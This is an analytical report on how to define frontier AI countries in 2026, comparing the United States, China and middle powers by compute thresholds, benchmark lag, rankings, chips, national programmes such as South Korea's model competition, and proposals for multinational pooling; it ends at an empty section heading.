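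Some governments have added other conditions. South Korea also uses a threshold of 10^26 operations, but its rules cover a model only if it is also state of the art and poses a severe enough risk, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026). China's draft would control a model that meets any one of three conditions: 10^26 operations, two trillion parameters, or a place in the global top ten. ChinaTalk counts four Chinese models with enough parameters, from Moonshot, Baidu and Alibaba, so China has at least three frontier developers by its own draft definition, though none by California's.

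### Counting by months behind

Every model that has led Epoch AI's index since 2023 is American. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months. If a country's models can be at most three months behind the leader to count as frontier, only the United States qualifies. China qualifies some of the time if the limit is six months, and nearly always if it is a year.

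Epoch AI calculates that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a seven-point gap represents about six months of progress. The pace seems to have held, as the top score was 154 in November 2025 and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gives 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

Estimates of China's lag in 2026 differ by only a few months. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in spring, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. DeepSeek had presented the model as roughly level with GPT-5.4, but in CAISI's private tests it performed more like the older GPT-5. The Decoder suspects that CAISI has a political agenda. Yet Britain's AI Security Institute, which has less obvious reason to play down Chinese models, put the same model and Zhipu's GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind, according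 to NDTV. In November Tom's Hardware suggested that the gap might reach nine months. Qian points out in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that people have kept saying China is catching up, although benchmarks have always shown it months behind.

France is harder to place. Mistral Medium 3, released in May 2025, scored 135 in Epoch AI's data, eight months after the first American model to score that high. The gap is 11 months if measured from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the last American leader that Mistral had fully matched. Both figures are uncertain because the score has a wide margin of error. At the low end, Mistral's model was only about as good as the original GPT-4, which was then more than two years old. France may therefore have passed a one-year test in spring 2025. By the end of the year, Epoch AI's data showed no higher French score, and 135 was 19 points, or about 16 months,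 behind the leader.

The United Arab Emirates has never been as close on this measure. Its Falcon-180B scored 111 in September 2023, well below the score of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 from 18 months earlier.

### Counting by rankings

Public rankings also show two countries at the frontier, but China's place changes from month to month. In July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 finished ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until the previous month, on Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) concluded that the American lead might have collapsed. By November, the best Chinese model was 18 points behind on the Artificial Analysis index.

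The size of the gap depends on the scale. In autumn, analysts at Bloomberg Intelligence found that Chinese models trailed American ones by only 3 per cent on LiveBench, another set of benchmarks, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. The gap between the best models on the Artificial Analysis index was 28 per cent. Neither percentage means much by itself, because the zero point of such a scale is arbitrary. On Epoch AI's index, a gap of 6 per cent at the end of 2025 corresponded to a lag of seven or eight months.

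Ranks have a similar problem. Only three of the 15 models ranked on LiveBench were Chinese, and the best of them came sixth. A top-five rule would have excluded China, and a top-ten rule would have included it. China's own draft accepts a top-ten place for overall performance, specialised skills, volume of use, safety or training efficiency, so it could include models far from the frontier.

### Counting by chips at home

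A country might have the hardware to train a frontier model without having trained one. A training run of 10^26 operations takes about 32,000 H100 chips running for 90 days. Woodward and Rogoyski treat a cluster of 100,000 chips as the working unit of frontier computing in 2026.

Most countries have nothing like this. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, which found that 39 countries hosted public cloud regions (groups of data centres whose computing is rented out) and that 30 of them had regions offering AI chips. The United States and China had 49 regions with AI chips, and all other countries together had 52. The study separates countries with chips suited to training from those with chips suited only to inference, so far fewer than 30 could have trained a frontier model in these regions. It did not cover private or government clusters. *An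 Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) lists such clusters in countries including Britain, Japan and South Korea, but mostly does not give the number of chips in them.

China passes at 10^26, or comes close, with Huawei's Horinger data centre alone. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Horinger's capacity at 7 per cent of that of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. The xAI site that Anthropic rents in full has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, so Colossus 2 must have at least that many, and Horinger at least 21,000. At the same utilisation, Horinger could complete the run in at most about four and a half months. Japan would also come close if Noetra builds its planned cluster of 27,500 processors.

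Having AI chips in the country is the easiest test to pass by spending money, and the least informative about the model the country would end up with. The government may not even be able to use those chips, since many cloud regions outside the United States and China belong to Amazon, Microsoft or Google.

### Developers and countries since 2023

The table uses Epoch AI's scores to compare years by a single rule. A developer counts if, by the end of a year, it had matched the previous year's best score.

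| End of | Score to match | Developers | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 118.6 (GPT-3.5) | 2: OpenAI, Anthropic | 1: United States |
| 2024 | 125.8 (GPT-4) | 9: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, xAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral | 3: United States, China, France |
| 2025 | 142.3 (o1) | 7: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot | 2: United States, China |

The 2023 figure is uncertain. Mistral and the Chinese company 01.AI missed the cutoff by about a point, well within the margin of error, so four developers in three countries would be almost as good an answer. The later fall is more certain, because even the top of the error range for Mistral's best 2025 score was almost six points short.

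More developers are near the frontier than in 2023, but probably no more countries than in 2024. The likely reason is that frontier models began improving faster. OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024, and the score to match rose by more than 16 points in the following year's count, compared with seven in the previous count. Meta, Microsoft and Mistral did not keep up, although Meta has since recovered.

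Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, finds the same split between companies and countries using the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which competition authorities use to measure concentration. The index is the sum of the squared market shares, scaled so that a monopoly scores 10,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized participants that would produce the same score. The index for developers was about 490 in 2025, equivalent to 20 equal-sized companies. The index for countries rose from 2,977 in 2023 to 5,539 in 2026, equivalent to a fall from 3.4 equal-sized countries to 1.8.

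The 2026 figure is based on only 23 models, up to July. In 2025, Chinese developers released 79 of the 164 models in Akimitsu's sample and American developers released 68, a concentration equivalent to no more than 2.5 countries with equal shares. With 164 models in one year, the sample includes many that were never close to the best, but even in this wider field, countries other than China and the United States have a small share.

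The two countries' industries look quite different. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, describes the American frontier as largely a contest between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while dozens of Chinese companies make competitive models. Meituan, a food-delivery company, trained LongCat 2.0 entirely on Chinese chips and released it in June 2026. Within weeks it was among the three most popular models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. Popularity there partly reflects price, so the ranking doesn't show that Meituan is at the frontier. Gul is right that China could withstand the failure of one or two of its developers, but all of them remain under one government.

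### Which country a developer belongs to

Schwab and colleagues used two criteria together to decide which countries count as middle powers. A country has a frontier developer if a company headquartered there had trained a model above California's threshold of 10^26 operations by 30 July 2026, according to published outside estimates. They chose this rule to distinguish governments that can regulate a model while its developer is deciding its capabilities from those that must deal with models from other countries.

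France and Canada are borderline cases in their study. France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere both train and release general-purpose models, so each government has a developer to regulate, but both companies' estimated compute is below the threshold.

The rule is inconsistent with the rest of the study, which treats the United States and China as the two countries with frontier AI. No Chinese model had crossed 10^26 either, so under the rule China should also have been a boundary case, or even a middle power. China differs from France in how good its models are, which a capability test would have shown directly.

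Britain is also among the twenty, although Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. Our World in Data assigns models to countries by the location of their makers' institutions and counts a joint model once for each country. Poleg, in *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, divides the compute of joint models equally. Britain can therefore get a whole Gemini model, half of one or, if ownership decides, none. Even with equal shares, Poleg finds that the United States and China had nearly all the estimated training compute in Epoch AI's database by August 2026. (Most recent Gemini models have no published compute estimate and so drop out of that calculation.)

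Legal authority is a clearer test. Britain can regulate what DeepMind's staff do in London and could probably stop some of it. But DeepMind's American parent, Google, controls the weights and the machines, and the London laboratory could not train a frontier model without Google's chips. If Washington ordered Google to cut off foreign users, as it ordered Anthropic to do in June 2026, Britain would have no obvious way to keep the service running. Britain therefore cannot secure a supply of frontier AI from DeepMind, so the pole is the United States.

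A developer that rents chips can train a model outside its own country. Chinese companies have trained models in data centres elsewhere in Asia, often on Nvidia chips. The host government could close the data centre, and Washington has tightened the rules on such rentals. But once training is over, the developer can take the weights home, and neither government can then stop it from running them on machines in China. China is therefore the pole in this case, although others can slow its training of the next model. Counting chips by location would wrongly credit the host country, which has the machines but no developer.

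Moving a company's headquarters abroad may do little to free it from its home government's authority. Manus, a Chinese start-up that makes AI agents, had moved to Singapore before Meta signed a deal to buy it in December 2025. The Chinese authorities had the deal reversed after a commerce ministry review and a separate security review. Manus is not a frontier developer, but ChinaTalk explains that the draft export rules would extend the same power to companies with controlled technology, by requiring a licence before a foreign owner could take control. A Chinese frontier developer that moved to Singapore would then still be under Beijing's authority, so its move would not make Singapore a pole.

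## National programmes and what they have produced

By August 2026, 67 countries other than the United States and China had at least one government-backed AI project. Twenty-one of the projects were training models from scratch, and their models are well behind the frontier. The best result so far is a South Korean model that ranked tenth in the world on the Artificial Analysis index in August. South Korea's government eliminated the model from the national programme that same month.

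Most of the counts come from CNAS, which defines a sovereign AI project as one that a government backs, ties explicitly to national strategic interests, and supports with substantial public investment in domestic computing, models or data. CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) excludes projects in the United States and China. A private company such as France's Mistral does not qualify on nationality alone.

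### Three ways to get a national model

A government that wants a national model can train one from scratch, fine-tune a foreign open-weight model, or pay a foreign company for AI that runs inside the country.

Training a model from scratch is the most expensive approach. The domestic developer chooses the design and data and sets every weight. Fine-tuning a foreign model costs far less, and CNAS finds that most countries with model projects choose it, usually to add a national language, local culture or specialist knowledge. The foreign developer has already determined most of what the model can do.

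Buying from an outside supplier is the quickest approach, and the closest example in the index is Abu Dhabi's Sovereign AI Cloud, which the American company Oracle runs inside the emirate on more than 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The government's data stay in Abu Dhabi, but the emirate has bought a place to run models, not a model of its own. CNAS lists the budget as $3.54 billion. By Woodward and Rogoyski's estimates, a cluster of 100,000 H100s would cost about the same, so the budget must cover much besides chips.

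South Korea's national competition required teams to train their models from scratch, but it was hard to define what counted. In January 2026 the science ministry dropped Naver Cloud, one of the favourites. The ministry found that Naver had fine-tuned existing foreign models, according to The Korea Herald's *LG, SKT, Upstage advance in Korea’s sovereign AI project*. The start-up Upstage and SK Telecom stayed in, although, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *LG AI Research discloses details of K-Exaone* (2026), critics also complained that Upstage's model resembled one from China's Zhipu AI and that the configuration of SK Telecom's resembled DeepSeek's.

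The distinction is reasonable, because a developer that copies a published design still has to do all the training. But a model trained from scratch can contain a good deal of foreign work. SK Telecom's *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) credits DeepSeek for the method its second model uses to select the relevant parts of a long text. Much of the English training text comes from a collection that Nvidia published, and "stronger open-source models" generated some of the rest. The model therefore learned partly by distillation, although SK Telecom trained all the weights itself.

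### Many projects, few large budgets

The index had one project in January 2023 and now has 185. CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026), a commentary on the same data, gives the total as 184. Governments launched 51 projects in the second half of 2025 and 41 in the first half of 2026. The ten newest countries on the list, including Ghana, Nepal and Paraguay, are all low- or middle-income. Ten countries have nearly 40 per cent of the projects. Forty per cent of the countries on the list have only one project each.

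Most governments are buying computing infrastructure. About 59 per cent of the projects involve infrastructure, 32 per cent models and 9 per cent data. Among projects launched in the first half of 2026, 80 per cent involved infrastructure.

CNAS counts about 63 model projects. Twenty-five name the foreign open-weight models they build on, 21 train from scratch, and the others do not disclose enough to tell. The number training from scratch has more than doubled since the end of 2024. CNAS's commentary gives their share as about 40 per cent, although 21 out of 63 is a third. The difference may come from projects that both train from scratch and build on foreign models. In *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, consensusdrift found four of these in an earlier edition of the CNAS index, and adding four to the 21 gives about 40 per cent.

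Most of the models are small. About two-thirds of those trained from scratch have fewer than 70 billion parameters, while Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion.

Ten countries account for roughly 90 per cent of the disclosed money, and the United Arab Emirates and Japan alone for almost two-thirds. Outside the top ten, a country's total is rarely more than a few hundred million dollars. These figures are rough because CNAS has to combine announced plans, signed contracts and money that governments have already spent, and it often can't tell from its sources which is which. A country can therefore move up the table by announcing a large plan, even if it hasn't yet installed any chips.

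A few hundred million dollars would rent the chips for one training run of 10^26 operations, at the rental prices calculated earlier. But most governments are dividing such sums among computing centres, datasets and services, and many projects are much smaller. The University of Cape Town's shared computing centre has a grant of about $4.2 million, and a new partition of the French supercomputer Adastra, with 112 AMD chips, cost €25 million.

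### South Korea's competition

South Korea has the best-documented programme, and its government has been unusually open about the problems. Nam (2026) reports in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* that the science ministry launched the programme in June 2025, aiming to reach at least 95 per cent of the performance of the leading global models. The ministry chose five teams and planned to eliminate teams in successive rounds until two remained.

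The first round, in January 2026, was meant to eliminate one team but eliminated two, Naver Cloud and the AI firm of the games company NC. LG AI Research came first, averaging 72 points across 13 tests. Its model, K-EXAONE, was then seventh among open-weight models on Artificial Analysis's ranking, behind models from China and the United States. The ministry later let a start-up, Motif Technologies, take one of the empty places.

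#### How big a run was A.X K1?

SK Telecom, a mobile-phone operator, led another of the teams. SK Telecom's *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 519 billion parameters, of which 33 billion are active at a time. The team trained it on about 10 trillion tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads. The rule of thumb from the previous section gives the training compute:

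6 × 33 billion × 10 trillion ≈ 2 × 10^24 operations

This is about a tenth of the compute used for the largest Chinese training runs, which ChinaTalk puts at roughly 2 × 10^25, and a fiftieth of California's threshold for a frontier model.

SK Telecom's own plan implies a somewhat higher figure than the rule. The company expected to use 1,024 Nvidia H200 chips for 75 days, each performing 3.84 × 10^14 useful operations a second, for a total of 2.55 × 10^24 operations. Some difference is normal, since the rule doesn't account for interruptions or part of the work on long texts. The plan comes to 1.8 million chip-hours, which would cost between $4 million and $5 million at the H100 rents used earlier.

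Many countries could carry out a training run of this size. Poland's Helios supercomputer, for example, has 464 Nvidia chips about as fast as an H100. At 40 per cent utilisation, it could complete A.X K1's training in about four months, but a run of 10^26 operations would take it 17 years.

A.X K1 did well for its size. Computer Weekly's *South Korea debuts foundation model in sovereign AI push* reports the developer's figures. A.X K1 scored 89.8 on AIME25, a set of competition mathematics problems, against 88.4 for DeepSeek-V3.1, and led by about six points on a coding test. DeepSeek-V3.1 was a strong open-weight model from the previous summer, so the comparison puts A.X K1 near other open-weight models, not near the frontier. SK Telecom released the weights under Apache 2.0, which allows commercial use, changes and redistribution.

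Its successor, A.X K2, has 688 billion parameters, again with 33 billion active. SK Telecom trained it on 8.5 trillion tokens for about 70 days, using 512 newer B200 chips. By the same rule, training took about 1.7 × 10^24 operations, less than for A.X K1, yet A.X K2 scored more than 30 points higher on some benchmarks. SK Telecom attributes much of the gain to better-chosen data. The team had collected 16.2 trillion tokens but lacked the time and chips to use more than about half, so it filtered heavily for quality and saved the hardest material for last.

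#### The second round

In August, South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT compared four models. Benchmarks counted for 40 points, a committee of ten experts for 35 and users for 25. *Ministry of Science and ICT Releases Detailed Scores for Second Round* (Kim, 2026) gives the results, and *750B 초거대부터 최대 처리 토큰 수 100만개까지…'독파모 4강' 스펙 비교* (서, 2026) lists the models' sizes and licences.

| Team and model | Parameters (active) | Artificial Analysis score | Benchmarks (of 40) | Experts (of 35) | Users (of 25) | Total | Commercial use |
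|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom, A.X K2 | 688 billion (33) | 35.0 | 22.2 | 29.3 | 19.1 | 70.6 | Yes, Apache 2.0 |
| Upstage, Solar Open2 | 250 billion (15) | 37.4 | 22.7 | 29.1 | 18.1 | 69.9 | Yes, if the product carries the Solar name |
| LG AI Research, K-EXAONE 2.0 | 750 billion (37) | 31.0 | 20.6 | 29.5 | 18.9 | 69.0 | Yes, Apache 2.0 |
| Motif, Motif 3 | 314 billion (13) | 47.4 | 24.6 | 27.1 | 14.1 | 65.8 | Only with Motif's permission |

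Motif was eliminated, although its model had the fewest active parameters of the competing models and scored highest by a wide margin on the Artificial Analysis index. *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (Lee, 2026) reports that the ministry itself said the model ranked tenth in the world and was the strongest from any country other than the United States and China. Under a top-ten rule, South Korea would have counted as a frontier country that month.

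User ratings decided the outcome. On benchmark and expert scores alone, Motif would have come second with 51.7 points and LG last with 50.1. Forty-nine heads of AI start-ups and 185 members of the public then tried the models through websites, and either group's marks alone would have been enough to put Motif last. Motif objected that people may prefer a famous company's model when they know who made it. There had also been suspicions of "benchmaxxing", or tuning a model to well-known tests. The ministry asked Artificial Analysis to investigate, and it found no sign of systematic memorisation, according to 안 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침"*.

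The ministry said Motif's model was less usable and harder to apply, and the model's licence, which forbids commercial use without permission, can't have helped. The competition was meant both to get Korean AI into offices and factories and to catch up with the frontier, and these purposes favoured different entrants. The ministry's reason is defensible for the first purpose but poor for the second.

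#### Why the government added a second programme

The three remaining teams each receive about 1,000 B200s for the second half of 2026. An official valued this at 40 billion won (about $30 million) per team, based on the cost of renting the chips for six months. At the speed implied by A.X K2's run, 1,000 B200s running continuously for six months would perform about 8.6 × 10^24 operations. So even a team that used its whole allocation on one run, leaving nothing for experiments, would have less than half the compute of the largest Chinese runs.

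By then the ministry had lost confidence in its own design. Officials said global competition had entered a different phase in April, when Anthropic previewed its Claude Mythos model. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, admitted in August that the evaluation system was behind global standards. In September newspapers reported that the ministry might cancel the last round, but it did not. Han Dong-hoon, an independent member of parliament, mocked the explanation that the world had changed. He wrote that American and Chinese AI had been advancing in 2025 too, and that a strategy had been missing.

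In October the ministry announced a separate frontier AI project, with 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) of public money. The state would invest the money as equity, probably in a company created for the purpose, so that the public shares in any returns (Nam 2026, *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*). Private investors would have to match the state's investment. About 3.9 trillion won would be spent on 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips and 800 billion won on training data. The teams had told the ministry that competing at the frontier would require pooling resources rather than giving more chips to rival teams.

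The new project would provide enough hardware for a single training run of 10^26 operations. Ten thousand chips could complete it in 90 days if each were at least 3.2 times as fast as an H100, which is likely for a chip two generations newer. The data budget of nearly $600 million is also realistic for current training. The chip price is surprisingly high, at about $290,000 each, compared with $30,000 to $50,000 per H100 in Woodward and Rogoyski's estimate for a whole cluster, so it presumably includes buildings, power or several years of operation.

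Keeping up afterwards is harder. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, so South Korea's 4.7 trillion won would cover about a month of that spending, or two months with the private money. The vice minister in charge, Ryu Je-myung, seems to accept this. *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"* (안, 2026) reports that Ryu told reporters on 2 October that it was unrealistic to compete on equal terms with American companies, and named the top Chinese models as a feasible target. President Lee Jae Myung set a higher goal, telling parliament in November that the aim was "world-leading performance", according to The Straits Times' *South Korea to double spending on AI and chips in 2027*.

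If South Korea's project reached the Chinese level, anyone who counts China as a frontier country would have to count South Korea too, which would make the field multipolar. But the project only starts in March 2027, and the Chinese models it aims to match will have improved by the time it produces results.

In October the ministry had not decided who would run the project. The old competition continues alongside it. The final two teams, now due to be chosen in February 2027, can join the frontier project or focus on models for particular industries. Lee (2026), in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*, quotes Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University, who pointed out that the first programme had also set out to build a frontier model and that next year's frontier will be different. Choi wants the government to define the new goal and say how long it should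 take. The National Assembly passed the 2027 budget on 2 December, with total spending slightly above the government's proposal (The Korea Times, *National Assembly passes record 825 trillion won budget for 2027*, 2026).

#### Where the Korean models stood at the end of 2026

LG released K-EXAONE 2.5 as a free service in November. According to *LG AI 'K-엑사원 2.0', 中 딥시크 따라잡았다...한국형 소버린 AI도 성장중*, LG's score on an office automation test rose from 16.9 points to 74.6 in eight weeks. The new model beat DeepSeek V4.1 Flash by a point or two on three of four agent tests, but lost to Zhipu's GLM-5.3 on three of four. LG ran these tests itself, and Flash is DeepSeek's lightweight model, so LG has not caught up with the best Chinese developers.

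The Korean models do much worse on the Artificial Analysis index. On 2 December, Upstage's Solar Pro 4 had 14 points, A.X K2 had 9 and K-EXAONE had 8, against 66 for Claude Fable 5.2, according to ITHome's *韩国政府宣称自研 AI 达海外付费服务九成性能，实测却与前沿模型最高差 58 分*. A.X K2 had scored 35 in August, but its score fell because Artificial Analysis had introduced a new version of the index with different tests. Motif 3, the best of the August models, was not on the new list.

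The target of 95 per cent was therefore never well defined. The same model can achieve a respectable share of the leader's score on one set of tests and only a seventh on another. The government has since said that its new public AI service performs 90 per cent as well as foreign paid services. A person in the industry responded that the government should publish which services it compared, how it measured them, and how much of the work foreign models did.

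### Other national programmes

**United Arab Emirates.** The country has tried all three ways of getting a model: it trained Falcon-180B from scratch in 2023, at least one later project builds on Alibaba's Qwen, and Abu Dhabi has its Oracle cloud. It is one of the two biggest spenders in the index but still has no developer at the frontier.

**Japan**, the other big spender, has also put much of its effort into computing, including an economy ministry programme to expand domestic cloud capacity. Its largest model project, the Noetra consortium, is meant for robots. That is a sensible choice for a country with strong manufacturing, but success would not give Japan a general-purpose frontier model, however large the cluster.

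**Saudi Arabia.** Aramco's model puts Saudi Arabia on the list of countries that have trained a model with more than 10^25 operations, but the country does not meet any test of the frontier based on what its models can do.

**India.** India has 11 projects in the index, and no country has more. Two of them produced the models that India showed at its AI Impact Summit in Delhi in February 2026. One model came from the start-up Sarvam, and the other, Param2, came from BharatGen, a university consortium with government funding. India also added four infrastructure programmes in the first half of 2026, including one of its largest AI clusters, and it runs AIKosha, a national platform for datasets. CNAS lists India with South Korea, Taiwan and the United Kingdom as one of the few places with working programmes for all three of computing, models and data. This combination helps keep trained people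 in the country, but it has not yet brought an Indian model close to the frontier.

**France.** Mistral, a privately funded company, has come closer to the frontier than most state programmes. The French state has mainly built supercomputers for researchers and, more recently, started a military AI programme. Mistral's record suggests that a good team with commercial customers matters more than a national plan. But one company is weak evidence, and Mistral also fell behind when the leaders sped up.

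**United Kingdom.** Britain has programmes at every level but no national general-purpose model comparable to Korea's or Switzerland's. Its main public AI machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia chips, each roughly as fast as an H100. A training run of 10^26 operations would occupy all of them for about 17 months.

**Switzerland.** Two federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus in September 2025. The larger version has 70 billion parameters, all of them active, and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, its training took 6.3 × 10^24 operations, about three times as many as A.X K1's. The licence is Apache 2.0, and the team also published the training code and documented the data, which hardly any commercial developer does. The aim was more to build a model that public bodies could inspect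 and trust than to beat OpenAI's.

Kazakhstan's approach is hard to classify because the country developed its national model, AlemLLM, with direct technical help from the Chinese company 01.AI, reportedly on a base model that 01.AI has not published.

### What a model below the frontier is good for

The best example comes from the Swiss canton of Ticino, where the authorities work in Italian and have to translate confidential documents. Using a foreign company's service would expose those documents. The canton fine-tuned Apertus for the task, and CNAS reports that the fine-tuned model translates them better than Meta's Llama Scout.

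This is a real but narrow success. Llama Scout is also an open-weight model, which the canton could have run on its own machines, and it was not among the best models when it was released. A fine-tuned model usually beats a general one at the task it was tuned for, so part of the advantage may come from the fine-tuning, which Ticino could also have applied to a foreign model. The case shows that a model far below the frontier can be good enough for official work, but not that Switzerland needed to train one from scratch.

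A large national model can also be used to train smaller ones. SK Telecom intends A.X K1 mainly as a "teacher" for models with 70 billion parameters or fewer, which Korean companies can run cheaply and adapt to their own industries. The ministry hopes for something similar from the competition's finalists. Governments have also started projects to build specialised models directly, such as a South Korean one for shipbuilding and a Taiwanese one for finance, in fields where companies have valuable data they would rather not send abroad.

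Language is a weaker argument for national models than it used to be. Kim Tae-yoon, who runs SK Telecom's model office, says A.X K1 learned in Korean from the ground up, unlike foreign models. A.X K2 leads the open-weight models it was tested against on two Korean benchmarks, but it was trained on more than three times as much English web text as Korean, because there is not enough good Korean text for a model of that size. K-EXAONE 2.0 scored below DeepSeek and Qwen on specialist knowledge in Korean. Big foreign models have evidently learned a lot of Korean, and a national model needs to be good in general before its knowledge of the language is much use.

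South Korea will soon find out whether ordinary people want such models. Its "AI for all" services are due to open on 15 December, according to The Korea Times' *AI services developed under gov't-led project to be launched on Dec. 15* (2026). Consortia led by SK Telecom, KT and Kakao will offer every citizen free, unlimited use of AI agents for tasks such as making phone calls, finding public services and filing taxes. The government is lending them computing power equal to 512 Nvidia B200 chips.

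ITHome reports that the rules require at least half of each service's model use to come from the consortium's own Korean model and at least another 30 per cent from other Korean companies' models. Foreign models may account for a small share, without subsidy. SK Telecom will close the foreign-model chatbot in its existing app, which has more than 10 million monthly users.

Bae argues for continuing with such models because industry does not always need the most capable AI, and cost, speed and security often matter more. Lee Seong-yeob, a professor at Korea University, doubts that users will agree, and expects companies and public bodies to switch to the better model if the frontier project succeeds. They can also switch to a foreign one now. The Korea Times' *Korea to debut gov't-backed AI agents, heating up competition with Pickle* (2026) reports that Pickle, an agent app from a US-based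 Korean start-up, gained more than 400,000 monthly users in just over 40 days this autumn and reached the top of Apple's list of free apps in Korea.

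## Whether several countries could build one together

A group of rich countries could afford to train a frontier model together, but no group has yet offered close to the money needed to stay at the frontier. Seven European governments launched a joint AI laboratory in December 2026 with more than €1 billion in resources. The most detailed public estimate of what a serious attempt would cost is about $500 billion.

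### Sharing the cost of training

The case for pooling in *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?* is that training, unlike inference, is a fixed cost. Countries would split the training bill, and each would then pay to run the model for its own people. A first model trained with 10^26 operations would cost about $850 million, including experiments. Eight countries working separately would spend about $6.8 billion on eight similar models, but together they could build one for about $106 million each.

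South Korea has budgeted $3.5 billion of public money by itself, so a rich country doesn't need partners for a first model. Partners matter more for later models. At its autumn 2026 rate, Anthropic spends almost $40 billion a year on computing. If two-thirds of that still goes on training, research and internal use, as it did in the first half of the year, a partnership would have to spend about $26 billion a year to match Anthropic. Each of eight members would pay $3.3 billion a year, nearly as much as South Korea has budgeted in total.

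If eight countries split the bill equally, each would pay an eighth of it, but growth would soon cancel the saving. Anthropic's bill has been growing fourfold a year. At that rate, each partner would be paying as much after 18 months as one country would have paid alone at the start.

If members trained a model together but each ran its own copy free of charge, the joint developer would have no income, and their governments would have to pay for every new model. Anthropic, by contrast, funds part of its research from what customers pay to use Claude. Licence fees would help, but members that used the model heavily would then pay more of the training cost than the others.

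### The Oxford blueprint

The fullest proposal is *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a memo by 29 researchers and policy specialists. Charles Martinet of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative led the drafting, and the Canadian AI scientist Yoshua Bengio is among the signatories. They argue that "bridge powers" can feasibly build frontier models if they pool their resources. These are countries with skilled people, data and computing, but too little of each to sustain frontier development alone.

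The memo puts the American share of the world's AI computing at about 75 per cent, China's at 15 and the European Union's at 5. González (2026), in *Europa reivindica su papel en la inteligencia artificial*, reports that European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen still gave Europe's share as 5 per cent this December. The memo's chart, which uses Epoch AI's data on computing clusters, shows the equivalent of 1,079,000 H100 chips in the United States, 231,000 in China and 79,000 in the other six G7 countries together. These add up to less than a tenth of the 16 million that Epoch AI estimates were running worldwide at the end of 2025. The shares may be about right, but the chart's American total is far too low a target for anyone trying to match the United States.

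Abecassis and colleagues also say that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers either come from or work in countries other than the United States and China, and that a well-funded project could "call home" many of them. The 100 are the most-cited people who list "machine learning" as a field on Google Scholar. A Canadian who has spent 20 years in California would count towards the 87, and so would a Chinese researcher in London, so the total doesn't show how many people would have to move. It also includes people from countries that might never join, and citations reward influential papers, often old ones, more than recent experience of training large models. The figure does show that few of the field's leading scientists have ties only to the United States and China, which is encouraging for recruiters, but a project would still have to hire its staff.

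The proposed partnership would have a few core facilities, fewer than the number of member states, so that enough good researchers work in the same place. Members would contribute money, chips, data or people. Their rights to use the results could depend on how much they contribute, roughly as at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Appointed managers would run the project day to day while member states oversee it, because consensus rules have slowed earlier joint ventures. Members would also jointly pay for expert labelling of training data, which is expensive and which companies rarely share.

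Some of the computing could stay in members' own data centres. Chips that train one model have to exchange results constantly, which works best over the short, fast links inside a single site. Newer methods let distant sites work separately for longer between exchanges. France's supercomputing agency and the University of Bristol are studying a version in which each centre trains on its own data and shares only the changes to the model. Confidential records would then stay in the centre that holds them, but the project is still research and hasn't shown that seven national computers can do the work of one large cluster.

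The memo puts the cost of the leading training run at $1.1 billion in 2026 and $6.6 billion in 2028. These projections start from Epoch AI's estimate of $480 million for Grok 4, which includes hardware and electricity, and multiply it by 2.4 every year. Kaplan later disclosed that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, which suggests the projections are too high for a single run. Abecassis and colleagues are therefore probably right that a group of countries could pay for such a run.

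They write that existing and planned computing would probably be enough to produce frontier models "in the next few years", but that keeping up would probably take significantly more investment. They estimate the cost of the infrastructure only roughly, at tens of billions of dollars, and give no figure for the yearly cost of keeping up.

### When the computing will arrive

Much of the planned computing capacity is late. Abecassis and colleagues counted on five European "gigafactories", each with more than 100,000 AI chips, by 2027. The European Union did not invite bids until July 2026 (Avcioglu, 2026, *EU launches tender for up to 7 AI gigafactories*). The Commission expects to choose the winners in early 2027, and the sites should open within 18 months of the contracts being signed, so most will probably not be running before the second half of 2028.

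According to Antena 3's *UE a lansat finanțarea de 30 de miliarde de euro*, the plan is now for four smaller sites with 25,000 to 75,000 chips each and three larger ones with 40,000 to 100,000 each. The total, between 220,000 and 600,000 chips, could still match the memo's. But a joint developer would have to compete for time on them with start-ups, universities, industrial companies and public authorities. The money is also uncertain, because the Commission has set aside €1 billion and hopes for another €4 billion from a budget that member states are still negotiating. The whole programme, including private money, comes to about €30 billion. The Decoder's *EU pools up to €30 billion for AI gigafactories* compares this with the more than $600 billion that large American technology companies plan to spend on data centres this year.

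### What a serious attempt might cost

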